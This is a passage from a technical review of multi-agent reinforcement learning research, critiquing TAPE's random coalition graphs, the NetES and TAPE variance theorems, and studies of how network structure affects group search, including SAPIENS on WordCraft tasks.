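To choose among the random models, Lou and colleagues generated 1,000 graphs of 12 agents with each and plotted them by average degree and edge connectivity. They took these measures to reflect how much agents cooperate and how badly CDM affects them. The ER graphs covered the whole area from edgeless to fully connected, far more of it than graphs from the other two models.

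They then trained stochastic TAPE with each model on MMM2. ER had the highest win rate, and the models that showed more variety in the plot performed better. Results with a fully connected graph varied widely between runs, which they attributed to CDM. They concluded that varied graphs let agents explore different cooperation patterns, such as different ways of dividing up the fighting, and used ER graphs in all other experiments.

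The plot is weak support for this conclusion, because no single ER setting could have produced it. With p = 0.5, practically all of 1,000 graphs of 12 agents would have an average degree between 3 and 8. Getting from edgeless to fully connected graphs requires varying p, which TAPE keeps fixed throughout a training run. On MMM2, with p = 0.3, agents average between 1.8 and 3.6 partners in about 95% of draws, so training covers only a small part of the range in the plot.

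In the other models, each setting fixes the number of links, so average degree varies only with the settings. A BA graph of 12 agents can never have an average degree above 6, so BA graphs can't appear in the denser half of the plot. WS graphs have no such limit. If K runs from 2 to 10, they form five columns that span almost the same range as ER graphs. Lou and colleagues don't report the settings for the 3,000 graphs in the paper. The README for their code has one example, a WS graph with 20 agents, K = 4 and a rewiring probability of 0.1. If they also held K fixed in the plot, they compared many ER densities with a single WS density.

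Edge connectivity is also an odd measure for this method. An agent adds up the utilities of its direct partners only, so only its own row of the adjacency matrix affects its update. Whether the whole graph is connected has no direct effect, and neither does path length, the property that gives small-world graphs their name. Clustering matters only because agents with the same partners receive similar signals at the same time.

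Which agents become partners, and how often this changes, could matter much more. The README example uses NetworkX, a standard Python library that places the agents on the ring in numerical order. If the program draws a new WS graph for every update, with ten agents, K = 4 and a rewiring probability of 0.1, two agents close together on the ring are partners about 90% of the time, and two distant agents about 8% of the time. In an ER graph of the same density, every pair has a 44% chance of being partners. BA graphs have a similar bias, because the agents with the lowest numbers join first and tend to be the hubs in every draw.

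So ER graphs may give agents more varied partners, but for a reason the plot doesn't show. That difference would be easy to remove by shuffling the agents' numbers before each update. Every pair would then be equally likely in all three models, and each graph drawn would still have its hubs or clustering. If WS and BA teams then performed as well as ER teams, ER's advantage would have come from the numbering rather than the shape of the graph. The README's example graph is also undirected, whereas TAPE's ER matrix is directed, so direction may be another difference between the families in the MMM2 test.

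A further problem is that Lou and colleagues don't report matching the network families for density on MMM2, the map on which they showed that performance depends on p. Network researchers often match density. *Impact of network topology on the performance of Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) pairs each BA graph with an ER graph made by reshuffling its links, which keeps the number of links the same. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) instead sets the parameters of its network models to give about the same density at every population size. The second approach is difficult with ten agents, because agents in ER teams on MMM2 average 2.7 partners, while those in the nearest BA graphs average 1.8 or 3.2 and those in the nearest WS graphs 2 or 4.

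Even if the measurements were perfect, three families are too few to establish that variety improves performance, because two unrelated rankings of three items agree completely one time in six. The researchers also measured only the graphs and the win rates, not what the units did. They could have recorded, for example, how often different units attacked the same enemy during training and checked whether ER teams tried more such combinations.

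Another useful control would replace the random links with a constant weight, so that every agent counts every partner's utility at 0.3 in each update. The average goal would be the same as with ER graphs at p = 0.3, but the coalitions would never change. If the team learned just as well, it would not need varied graphs.

### How many links are best

The evidence that density matters is stronger than the evidence about network families. On MMM2, Lou and colleagues varied p from 0 (DOP) to 0.9 in the stochastic version and from 0.05 to 1 (PAC) in the deterministic one. In both, performance rose with p and then fell. They measured the stochastic version at the end of training but the deterministic version halfway through, so the deterministic results show learning speed rather than final performance.

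This pattern would be expected if links both help cooperation and spread mistakes. However, the settings differ between versions, and the stochastic version always has the lower p in the StarCraft table. A good density for one method therefore cannot be assumed to suit another, even with the same team and task.

Lou and colleagues looked for the trade-off more directly with a graph search. For each agent and each update, the search works as follows:

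1. Draw several ER graphs.
2. Compute the policy that the agent would have after an update with each graph.
3. Estimate the team's value for each of these policies, with all other agents' policies unchanged.
4. Keep the policy with the highest value.

They then compared how often each link appeared in the chosen graphs with how often it would appear by chance. When p was 0.01, the search tended to select graphs with more links, and when p was 0.3, graphs with fewer. Without the search, links appeared at the expected rate. Lou and colleagues conclude that sparse teams benefit from more links and dense teams from fewer.

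A simpler explanation for the result at p = 0.01 is that the search would favour links even if they were useless on average. At that density an agent has no partners in most of the candidate graphs, and all those graphs lead to the same policy. A graph with a link leads to a different policy. The search picks that graph if its policy is better, and otherwise picks one of the identical candidates. With ten candidates, a link that helped and hurt equally often would appear in about 4% of the chosen graphs instead of 1%.

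The result at p = 0.3 is more convincing, because the search removed links even though this selection effect should favour extra links there too. But it is hard to reconcile with the other experiments. The search covered a team of ten, which matches only MMM2 among the six maps, and on that map Lou and colleagues used p = 0.3 for stochastic TAPE and 0.5 for deterministic TAPE. If 0.3 is already too dense, it is unclear why they did not choose a lower value.

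One possible answer is that the search looks only one update ahead. An extra link may make the next policy slightly worse but still help the team later, for instance by moving it away from a local optimum. The search also relies on the critic's estimates, and choosing the highest of several estimates tends to select one that is too high. The search shows that links can do immediate harm, but it can't identify the best density for a whole training run.

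### Choosing partners for a reason

A random graph often leaves out an agent's most important partner and includes an irrelevant one. Lou and colleagues leave learning the graph to future work and warn that optimizing it could reduce the variety of coalitions. Other researchers have approached the same problem by asking whose rewards an agent can affect.

*Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (2021) defines each agent's relevant set as the agents whose future rewards depend on its actions. The paper proves that removing the rewards of agents outside this set from the agent's update introduces no bias. Like TAPE's coalitions, these sets can overlap and change over time, but they depend on the situation rather than a random draw. The method learns them with an attention mechanism, a part of the neural network that assigns a weight to every other agent.

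*Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) later added this idea to a standard policy gradient method. In its collision-avoidance task, agents were split into several teams, and each agent's reward depended only on its own team. Averaged over 5,000 episodes, the learned weights were clearly above zero for teammates and near zero for everyone else, so the method had learned the correct coalitions by itself. The variant with graded weights beat all other methods in every environment but one, where QMIX did better. However, such methods need separate rewards for the agents, while TAPE was designed for teams that receive only a common reward.

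Rashwan and colleagues use an influence graph that is known in advance rather than learned. They divide each agent's reward equally among the agents that directly influence it, including the agent itself. If three agents can affect a reward of 6, each receives 2. Later rewards are divided again along the graph for each step of delay, so they reach more distant agents in smaller shares, which discounting reduces further. The agents' values still average to the value of the whole team. In their experiments, this method improved average reward by up to 11% over critics that used either the whole team's reward or the sum of all rewards an agent could have influenced. It may work less well when the interactions change over time or distant agents have to coordinate.

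Wang and colleagues address CDM without a graph. For each recorded situation in StarCraft, their method draws ten joint actions from the current policies, estimates the team's value for each and makes only the best two more likely. A good action paired with a partner's mistake usually falls outside the top two, so no agent learns from that pairing. In the game with rewards of 2, −4, −1 and 0, two agents that still act at random would produce the best pair of actions at least twice in about three-quarters of batches of ten. The method could still fail in this game because its critic uses a monotonic mixing network, which can't represent all four rewards correctly.

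On nine StarCraft maps, five of which TAPE had also used, the method matched or beat DOP and five other baselines. Replacing the nonlinear critic with a linear one made little difference on easier tasks but clearly hurt performance on harder ones. Stochastic TAPE keeps DOP's linear critic, so it probably has the same weakness, which no choice of coalitions would fix. The study used three seeds and did not include TAPE among its baselines, so it did not test whether random coalitions add anything to a better critic.

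## What the diversity theorems prove

NetES and TAPE each include a theorem meant to explain why random links help. Both theorems are about update diversity, the variance of parameter updates, which the researchers treat as a sign of exploration. If updates vary more, the agents should search more of the space of possible policies. Neither theorem shows that ER graphs are better than WS or BA graphs, and their implications about density conflict. The NetES theorem suggests that a fully connected group explores least, while the TAPE theorem implies that it explores most.

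### The NetES bound

Adjodah and colleagues consider a single iteration in which N agents update their parameters, and ask how much the updates differ from agent to agent. Their theorem sets an upper limit on this variance:

variance across agents ≤ (R² / Nσ⁴) × (reachability × f − homogeneity × g)

R is the largest reward after scaling and σ is the size of the noise. The quantity f grows with the distance between the positions the agents tried and the positions they started from, and g is σ²/N times the square of the summed noise. Only two terms depend on the graph:

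- Reachability is the square root of the number of two-step routes, divided by the square of the lowest degree. A two-step route goes from an agent to a neighbour and on to one of that neighbour's neighbours.
- Homogeneity is the square of the lowest degree divided by the highest. It equals 1 when all degrees are the same.

High reachability and low homogeneity raise the limit.

The earlier example has three agents with noise of 1, 0.5 and −1 and reward weights of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and both σ and the learning rate are 1. Each agent counts as its own neighbour, so without a link between agents 1 and 3 the degrees are 2, 3 and 2. There are 2² + 3² + 2² = 17 two-step routes, which gives a reachability of √17 / 2² = 1.03 and a homogeneity of (2/3)² = 0.44. The last column of the table shows the variance of the steps that the agents actually take under the published formula.

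| Graph | Degrees | Reachability | Homogeneity | Upper limit | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3, 3, 3 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.18 | 0 |
| No link between 1 and 3 | 2, 3, 2 | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.006 |
| Edgeless | 1, 1, 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.006 |

Removing the last two links raises the upper bound on the variance from 0.33 to 0.56, but the actual variance stays the same, so raising the bound doesn't necessarily increase the variance. Adjodah and colleagues partly accept this. They present the bound as showing what a network could do, and say that choosing the best network would require a lower bound. But they then use the upper bound to explain why some families performed better.

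The paper also defines reachability in two ways. The theorem and the appendix square only the lowest degree, as above, while the discussion in the main text squares the whole fraction. Under the second definition, every graph whose agents all have the same degree has a reachability of N, including both a ring and a fully connected graph. The estimates for ER graphs also differ, with 1/√(pN) in the main text and 1/(p√N) in the appendix. For 1,000 agents at a density of 0.1, these equal 0.10 and 0.32. Both estimates fall as density rises, so the claim that sparser ER graphs have higher reachability holds under either.

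The derivation of the homogeneity term has a more serious problem. It replaces every reward with the smallest one and treats the result as a lower bound on the squared average update. This fails when some rewards are positive and others negative, as they always are after NetES centres them. For example, two equal noise terms with rewards of 1 and −1 cancel, so the average update is zero, but the proof's lower bound on its square is above zero.

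The homogeneity term would hardly matter anyway. When all agents start from the same parameters, the reachability term is on average about N times as large for any single parameter, even in a fully connected graph. With 1,000 agents, homogeneity can change the bound by only about a thousandth. NetES also tries each noise vector together with its negative, and if both count in the sum, g is zero.

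### Whether the bound favours ER graphs

Adjodah and colleagues generated graphs from each family and reported that ER graphs had the highest reachability and the lowest homogeneity. The homogeneity result is surprising because low homogeneity means very unequal degrees, and hubs distinguish BA graphs from the other families.

Simple estimates give the opposite result at equal density. With 1,000 agents and about 20 neighbours each, a BA graph has m = 10. By the square-root rule, its largest hub has about √1,000 times the lowest degree, so homogeneity is about 0.001. A hub half that size would give 0.004. For the ER graph, the paper's appendix puts the lowest and highest degrees two standard deviations from the mean, at about 11 and 29, which gives a homogeneity of 0.14. More realistic extremes for 1,000 agents are about 7 and 35, which give 0.04, still ten times the higher BA figure.

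The same holds for the 100 agents that Adjodah and colleagues trained on Ant-v1 at a density of 0.5. The appendix's rule gives the ER graph a homogeneity of about 0.45. In a BA graph with m = 45, the last node added has 45 links and the first ends up with around 90, so homogeneity is at most about 0.25. WS graphs have the highest homogeneity of the three because their degrees are nearly equal.

Reachability doesn't clearly rank the graph families either. In the example with 1,000 agents, it is about 8 for the BA graph. For the ER graph, it is about 5 if the least connected agent has 11 links but 13 if that agent has 7, so one poorly connected agent can determine which family looks more exploratory. The researchers' plot may mostly reflect density, since its caption attributes the result to "sparser" ER graphs.

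### Density and the missing divisor

The theorem's prediction about density depends on whether each agent divides its sum by its number of neighbours, as in the proof, or by N, as in the published algorithm. For an ER group whose agents all start from the same parameters, as they do after every broadcast, it is easy to calculate the variance across agents directly:

- If each agent divides by its degree, the variance is proportional to (1 − p)/p. It is nine times as high at a density of 0.1 as at 0.5.
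- If each agent divides by N, the variance is proportional to p(1 − p). It is highest at a density of 0.5 and falls by almost two-thirds at 0.1.

In the density experiment, performance improved as the graph became sparser. Update diversity could explain this if the code divided by degree, but not if the code followed the published algorithm, because under that algorithm diversity falls as density drops below 0.5.

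### TAPE's two theorems

Lou and colleagues prove two results about stochastic TAPE. Theorem 1, a policy improvement result, guarantees that a sufficiently small TAPE update never lowers the team's expected reward when policies are tabular, meaning that they store a separate probability for each action in each situation.

The proof first shows that the critic ranks an agent's actions correctly, given how the other agents currently behave. Lemma 3 then shows that actions with higher values get larger increases in probability. Since an agent's probabilities must add up to one, probability moves from worse actions to better ones.

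This holds for any graph, including an edgeless one. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) had already proved essentially the same result for DOP in *Off-Policy Multi-Agent Decomposed Policy Gradients*. Theorem 1 therefore shows that links do not harm the expected update, but it gives no reason to add them.

Theorem 2 is meant to supply that reason. It compares TAPE on an ER graph with DOP and concludes that TAPE's updates have a higher variance, by an amount proportional to p². The proof defines the TAPE update as an average over all the graphs that the ER model could draw. Averaging gives every partner a constant weight of p:

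average TAPE update = DOP update + p × (sum of the partners' contributions)

Multiplying a random quantity by p multiplies its variance by p², which is the result.

But averaging over the graphs removes their randomness before the variance is calculated. The theorem therefore describes a team in which every agent always counts every partner at weight p. The coalitions never change, so the theorem can't show that varying them helps.

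If the graph stays random, the extra variance is proportional to p instead, provided the partners' contributions average zero, as utilities do. At p = 0.1, the setting for three of the six StarCraft maps, the extra variance is ten times what Theorem 2's formula gives, so the theorem leaves out most of the variance that random graphs create.

The theorem doesn't rank the graph families either, since it only makes a comparison with an edgeless graph. Extending the calculation to WS and BA graphs gives no advantage to ER. If all partners' utilities are equally noisy, the extra variance in an agent's update depends only on its number of partners. At equal density, the average extra variance across the team is the same in all three families, although hubs in a BA graph have more of it than other agents.

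### Why the theorems disagree about density

Both p and p² are largest at p = 1, so a fully connected team is the most diverse by TAPE's measure, although it is the least diverse by the NetES measure. The TAPE paper cites the NetES paper for the idea of measuring exploration by the variance of updates, but the two papers measure different variances.

Adjodah and colleagues compare the steps that different agents take within one iteration. In a fully connected NetES group, all agents take the same step, so the variance is zero, however good or bad that step is. Lou and colleagues instead measure how much one agent's update would change if its partners had happened to act differently. With more partners, more chance events affect that update.

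If ten agents all add the same random number to their parameters, each agent's update is unpredictable, so TAPE's measure is high. But the agents all move by the same amount, so the NetES measure is zero. Spread between agents matters more for a parallel search like NetES, because it lets the agents test different policies at the same time. A TAPE team tests one joint policy at a time, and variance in its updates only makes that policy's path more erratic.

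### What a partner's utility adds on average

In stochastic TAPE, as mentioned earlier, the partners' terms average out to zero. Neither paper draws this conclusion, but it follows from TAPE's formulas in four steps:

1. For each link, agent i multiplies its partner's value by its own score, ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ). The score is the direction in parameter space that makes the action i has just taken more likely.
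2. The critic is a weighted sum with a separate part for each agent. The partner's part depends on the situation and the partner's action, but not on what agent i did.
3. Given what they have observed, the agents choose their actions independently. The average of score times value is therefore the average score times the average value.
4. The average score is always zero. Weighting each action's score by its probability and adding up gives the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1 and cannot change.

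For example, suppose an agent plays a₀ 80% of the time and its single parameter is the log-odds of a₀. Its score is 0.2 after a₀ and −0.8 after a₁, so it averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Suppose also that, whatever the agent does, a partner's utility is 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. The partner's term in the agent's update then ranges from −0.8 to 2.4 but averages zero, so the link adds only noise.

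Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, state the general rule that any function of the situation and the other agents' actions adds zero to an agent's expected gradient. Researchers normally use this rule to reduce noise in the update by subtracting a baseline that varies with that noise. TAPE adds the partner's value, but not to reduce noise.

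Lou and colleagues use the same rule in their appendix. To simplify the update, they remove each partner's average value on the grounds that its expected contribution is zero. The partner's actual value doesn't depend on agent i's action either, so the same step would remove it, leaving DOP.

Consistent with this, Lemma 3 writes the increase in an action's probability as a positive multiple of the agent's own value for that action, plus a constant C that contains all the partners' terms. Since C is the same for every action, it can't make one action more attractive than another, and it disappears once the probabilities sum to one. The proof of Theorem 1 works because the partners don't influence the expected update.

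This undermines the claim that linked agents maximize each other's utilities. An agent can learn to help a partner only if the critic represents how the agent's action changes the partner's value. A weighted sum has no term for that effect, and adding links does not create one.

The argument concerns the average over many samples, but a real update uses one batch, and noise can still change where training ends up. Two agents that count each other also react to the same events, so their random movements are correlated, which may matter over several updates. The argument also does not cover the graph search that Lou and colleagues ran, because that search chooses a graph after estimating which update would be best, and so can favour useful noise over harmful noise.

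Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a centralized critic, with access to all agents' histories and actions, gives the same expected gradient as separate critics for each agent. The centralized critic's gradient has at least as much variance. In their analysis, too, extra information about teammates does not by itself solve problems of cooperation.

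### Whether the extra noise could help

Lou and colleagues count the variance that partners cause as exploration. In the DOP paper, Wang, Han and colleagues treat such variance as the symptom of CDM, the problem TAPE is supposed to reduce. They tested this in a game with three agents and 14 actions, in which one combination of actions earned 10 and all others lost 10. DOP's gradients varied much less than those of COMA and MADDPG, which both use an undivided central critic, and DOP performed better.

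Most work on policy gradients takes the DOP view. Kuba and colleagues prove that the excess variance from other agents can grow in proportion to their number. They improved results on StarCraft and simulated robots by reducing variance. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes randomness from other agents' actions as something a central critic should average out.

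But noise sometimes helps a lot. In *Policy Regularization via Noisy Advantage Values for Cooperative Multi-agent Actor-Critic methods*, Hu, Hu and Liao (2021) mixed Gaussian noise into the advantages of MAPPO, a standard policy gradient method with a central critic. The noise had a weight of only 5–6% and contained no information about partners. On three StarCraft maps that TAPE also used, the median win rate rose from 25% to 85% (5m_vs_6m), from 15% to 90% (6h_vs_8z) and from 3% to 100% (corridor).

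Hu and colleagues also found that the agents' policies stayed random for longer in a variant with noise in the critic's input. With plain MAPPO, the policies quickly became nearly deterministic on one hard map, and the agents got stuck without winning. TAPE's random links could plausibly improve on DOP in the same way, by preventing agents from settling on a policy too early, without any coalition effect.

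This evidence is indirect. Hu and colleagues tuned the noise separately for each map, and MAPPO's agents, unlike DOP's, already all learn from the same noisy advantage. On MMM2, where Lou and colleagues compared the graph families, Hu and colleagues chose a noise level of zero for MAPPO, which won 96% of battles. Direct noise also made win rates vary widely between runs on some maps.

Update variance is therefore a poor measure of exploration. Doubling the learning rate quadruples it, and random jitter that the next update cancels would also raise it. It doesn't measure whether agents try new combinations of actions or find better ones. Lou and colleagues found that TAPE's win rate on MMM2 rose and then fell as p increased, while the variance in Theorem 2 kept rising.

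### Why the deterministic version is different

The zero-expectation argument works only if the critic is a sum of separate parts. Deterministic TAPE instead uses a nonlinear mixing network, in which a partner's value can change how much the agent's own value affects the output.

Suppose the network computes Q₁ + Q₂ + Q₁Q₂, with Q₂ = 2. Raising Q₁ by a small amount then raises the result by three times that amount. If TAPE leaves agent 2 out of the coalition, it sets Q₂ to zero, and the same increase in Q₁ raises the result by only that amount. The link therefore triples agent 1's step, and this effect does not average out, because it multiplies the agent's own learning signal instead of adding an unrelated number to it.

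If the network is monotonic, links change only the size of a step in any one situation. Even then, larger steps in some situations change what the agent learns overall, because one neural network chooses its actions in all of them. Agents might, for example, learn more from moments when their partners are in a strong position. Coalitions can therefore have an effect in deterministic TAPE, though neither theorem covers that version. Wang, Han and colleagues show that with a linear critic, each agent's deterministic update depends only on its own part of the critic, so the effect would vanish in this version too.

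### Separating noise from coalition effects

A first test that needs little compute would be to freeze the policies of a stochastic TAPE team partway through training, collect many batches and average the part of the gradient that comes from partners. If the derivation is right, this average should shrink towards zero as the number of batches grows.

To find out whether the noise is useful, one could then train four versions of the same team, with many more than four seeds each:

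- DOP, without links.
- Stochastic TAPE, with its usual random links.
- TAPE with shuffled utilities, where each agent receives its partners' utilities from randomly chosen other moments in the batch. The amount of noise stays about the same, but it no longer has anything to do with the current situation.
- DOP with Gaussian noise of the same variance as TAPE's partner terms.

If the last three did equally well and all beat DOP, noise alone would explain TAPE's advantage. If ordinary TAPE beat both the shuffled and the Gaussian versions, the timing of the partners' real utilities would matter, perhaps because linked agents change their behaviour together. Recording how random the policies remain during training would help show how any benefit arises.

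The same reasoning improves the constant-weight control suggested earlier for TAPE. Giving every partner a weight of 0.3 matches the average weight of random links with p = 0.3 but produces less than a third of their noise. A weight of √0.3, or about 0.55, would match the noise. If a team with that constant weight did as well as one with random links, there would be little reason to expect ER, WS and BA graphs of equal density to perform differently in stochastic TAPE.

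## Sharing experience: when slower spread helps a group search

One question in the research on group search that inspired NetES is how fast a good find should spread. If it spreads quickly, the whole group can use it, which researchers call exploitation. But everyone may then drop what they were trying before, and one of those paths might have led to something better. Continuing to try such paths is called exploration.

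The graph affects this trade-off by changing how fast discoveries spread. In a fully connected group of 100 agents, a discovery can reach everyone in one round. On a ring it takes 50 rounds to reach the far side, and the agents there keep improving their own solutions in the meantime. Researchers in this field call graphs with short paths "efficient", although an efficient graph may give worse results.

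In *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation*, Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues (2022) studied the question in deep reinforcement learning with SAPIENS, a system in which ten agents share stored experience. When early rewards were misleading, agents connected by a sparse graph that changed over time clearly outperformed fully connected agents. They tested a small-world graph but no ER or BA graphs, so we can't rank the three families from their results.

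### Why studies of group search disagree

Simulations often use an NK landscape as the problem. A solution is a string of N binary digits, and K is the number of other digits that affect each digit's contribution to the payoff. When K = 0, the landscape has a single peak, which an agent can reach by changing one digit at a time and keeping every improvement. As K rises, the landscape becomes rugged and has many local optima, which are solutions that changing any one digit can't improve, even though better solutions exist elsewhere.

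In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated agents on rugged landscapes. Each agent copied its best neighbour if that neighbour was doing better, and otherwise tried a change of its own. Fully connected groups improved faster, but groups on a lattice did better in the long run. The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. Lazer and Friedman raised payoffs to the eighth power, so a solution worth 90% of the maximum counts as only 43%, which makes getting stuck look very bad.

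Experiments with people then gave the opposite result. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 searched a map for the position with the highest payoff. Groups in efficient networks did better, even though the map had many peaks. Density cannot explain this, because every participant had three neighbours in all eight networks.

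Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) showed in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* that both results can be right if the two groups copied differently. They simulated 100 agents on ten networks, using landscapes with N = 15. In each of 200 rounds, an agent looked at the solutions of usually three neighbours. Under the "best member" rule, it considered the one with the highest payoff, and under the "conformity" rule, it considered the most common one. The agent adopted that solution only if it had a higher payoff than its own, and otherwise tried changing one digit of its own solution.

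On rugged landscapes, the ranking of the networks reversed between the best-member rule and conformity. Barkoczi and Galesic correlated average payoff with each network's diameter, which is the number of steps between the two agents farthest apart. The correlation was 0.83 under the best-member rule and −0.77 under conformity, so slower networks tended to do better under the first rule and faster networks under the second. These figures rest on only ten networks, some with the same diameter. But agents had 19 neighbours each in every network except the fully connected one, so most of the comparison holds density fixed.

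The copying rule affects how fast a solution spreads. Suppose one neighbour in ten has found a better solution. An agent that copies the best of three neighbours will see it 27% of the time. An agent that copies the most common solution must see it at least twice, which happens only 3% of the time. Once 60% of neighbours have the solution, these chances rise to 94% and 65%. Conformity slows the spread of new solutions while they are rare, so the group keeps exploring even when paths are short. Short paths then help the best solutions spread. In the simulations, conformity with three neighbours beat the best-member rule on every network.

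Nobody recorded which rule the participants in Mason and Watts's study followed, but they were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that at least two of their three neighbours shared, which looks like conformity.

But people do not always do better on efficient networks. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran a data science competition with groups of 10 and 20. Groups on ring lattices with four neighbours per person beat fully connected groups in all eight trials, on both the best and the average solution. Participants had strong incentives to improve at every step, which may have encouraged them to copy the current leader. The slower network also had far fewer links, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of long paths from that of low density.

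Changing what agents share can also reverse which network does better. In *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025), 16 simulated agents with different skills searched a rugged landscape. An agent either copied its best neighbour's position or collaborated by having its neighbours use their skills to find better moves from its current position. A line of agents beat a fully connected group when agents only copied, but the fully connected group won when they only collaborated, because advice doesn't pull agents towards the same position.

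Akçakır and colleagues also found that copying raised the group's average payoff but lowered its best payoff below what the same agents found separately. A group could get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later. When they did this, fully connected groups beat the line network after even one round of collaboration.

### Combining separate discoveries

Diversity helps in a more specific way when the best solution combines parts that different agents have found. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested such a problem experimentally. Groups of six people tried to make a virtual remedy from three ingredients at a time, with 72 trials each. Two of the 56 possible starting combinations produced a new ingredient, A1 or B1, and each led to its own series of better remedies. A group needed both A3 and B3 to get beyond the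 third level.

In fully connected groups, each player saw the remedies of all five others after every trial. Partially connected groups were split into three pairs, and players saw only their partner's remedies, apart from occasional visits between pairs that began at trial 36. Half of the fully connected groups found A3 and a third found B3, but none found both. Seven of the 12 partially connected groups found both, and all seven then combined them. The fully connected groups were ahead early on, but on average they produced their best remedy after only 35 trials.

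In three of the five partially connected groups that failed, all three pairs had followed the same chain, so they had nothing to combine. Chance would produce about this many such groups, since three pairs each picking one of two chains at random all agree a quarter of the time. In the other two groups, the pairs started on different chains but converged after a visit, because one chain was further along and looked better. The pairs therefore have to stay separate long enough for both chains to become useful.

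Derex and Boyd use this to explain why their result differs from that of Mason and Watts. A stuck player on a map can jump to any other position, but nobody in the remedy task can reach the fourth level without first developing both chains. By the time players are stuck, the less developed chain offers too little reward to attract anyone.

The experiment compares only two arrangements, and the partially connected groups were both sparse and changing, so it does not show whether a fixed sparse graph would have worked as well. Later work suggests that separation helps only up to a point. In the model in *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), populations accumulate the most innovations at intermediate levels of fragmentation.

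### How SAPIENS shares experience

Each SAPIENS agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each possible action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and acts at random 1% of the time. It records every step, including the situation that followed, in a memory called a replay buffer. It then trains on random samples of these records. Because a DQN can learn from actions it would not currently choose, it can also learn from another agent's records.

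Every agent practises alone in its own copy of the environment. After an episode, it shares experience with a fixed probability. When it shares, it draws a separate random batch of records for each neighbour and adds it to that neighbour's buffer. A neighbour may later pass the same records on, so experience can travel across several links. Path length can therefore matter more than in NetES, where frequent broadcasts reset all the agents.

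This way of sharing resembles both copying rules that Barkoczi and Galesic compared. A random batch contains mostly common experiences, so a rare discovery spreads slowly from the agent that made it. But once another agent receives a record of a high reward, Q-learning raises that agent's estimate for the action that earned it, however few agents have tried it.

The tasks come from WordCraft, a game in which an agent combines two elements to create a new one, such as earth and water to make mud. Later elements in a chain earn more. Nisioti and colleagues designed three tasks:

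- In the single-path task, there is one chain, and each new element needs the previous one plus a basic element.
- In the merging-paths task, there are two chains, A and B. An agent that has made two elements on each can continue along either one or combine them to open a third chain, which pays most. The remedy experiment inspired this task.
- In the best-of-ten task, there are ten separate chains, and one pays more than the others.

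The last two tasks are deceptive, meaning that following short-term reward leads to a local optimum.

The small-world graph was a WS graph with K = 4 and a rewiring probability of 0.2. The changing graph consisted of five pairs of agents. Occasionally one agent left its partner to join another pair, normally for ten episodes, and only one agent could be away at a time.

### Results on the three tasks

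Group success is the share of runs in which at least one agent found the best sequence. For the single-path task, the table gives the average number of training steps before the first agent succeeded, and the further steps until all ten had.

| Graph | Links | Single path: first success | Single path: further steps until all succeed | Merging paths: group success | Best of ten: group success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
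| No sharing | 0 | 236,000 | 600,000 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Changing pairs | 5 or 6 | 237,000 | 109,000 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Ring | 10 | 235,000 | 70,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Small-world | 20 | 253,000 | 49,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fully connected | 45 | 311,000 | 51,000 | 0 | 0 |

On the single path, every group succeeded in every run. Sharing did not help the first agent to succeed, but it greatly shortened the time the others needed to catch up. They caught up fastest on the small-world and fully connected graphs and slowest with changing pairs, which confirms that the graphs differed in how fast a solution spread.

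The fully connected group never succeeded on merging paths. Two standard systems in which ten workers feed a single learner had success rates of 0 and 0.05. The changing graph did significantly better than these three and the ring.

Nisioti and colleagues give the changing graph's success rate as 0.65 in the text but 0.75 in a table. The table's standard deviation of 0.48 fits 0.65 better, since 13 successes in 20 runs give a standard deviation of 0.49, while 15 give 0.44.

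The small-world score of 0.3 did not differ significantly from any other method's. Its reported standard deviation of 0.483 matches three successes in ten runs, whereas six in 20 would give 0.470. The small-world group may have had only ten runs, although the paper reports 20 for each method. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%, a range that includes the scores of the ring, the changing graph and the agents that did not share.

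The evidence that sharing is better than not sharing is weaker. The changing graph succeeded in 65% of runs and the separate agents in 40%, but with 20 runs each, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The 40% is also strangely low. A single DQN trained alone found the best sequence in 30% of runs, so at least one of ten independent agents should find it in 97%. Perhaps the separate agents had less practice each, or something in the set-up made them fail in the same runs. Until someone explains the gap between 40% and 97%, the results show that a changing graph is better than a dense one, but not that it is better than no sharing.

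The best-of-ten task provides stronger evidence for sharing. The changing graph succeeded in 60% of runs, significantly more than any other method, while the separate agents never succeeded. With ten chains to check, each agent has much less searching to do when it can learn from others.

### Measuring diversity directly

Nisioti and colleagues measured diversity by counting the unique experiences in the agents' memory buffers, whereas the NetES and TAPE papers use the variance of updates. Individual diversity is the number of unique experiences in one agent's buffer, and group diversity is the number in all the buffers combined.

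Sharing can raise one of these two measures while lowering the other. Suppose two agents have room for four records each. The first has followed chain A and holds a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₃ again, while the second holds b₁, b₂, b₃ and b₃. Each has three unique records, and the pair has six. If they exchange copies of their first two records and overwrite their last two, both hold a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂. Each agent now has four unique records, but the pair has only four, because a₃ and b₃ were overwritten.

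In the single-path task, fully connected agents had the highest individual diversity and the lowest group diversity. They also switched between sequences of actions more often than the other agents, and Nisioti and colleagues suggest that this instability cancelled the benefit of more varied data.

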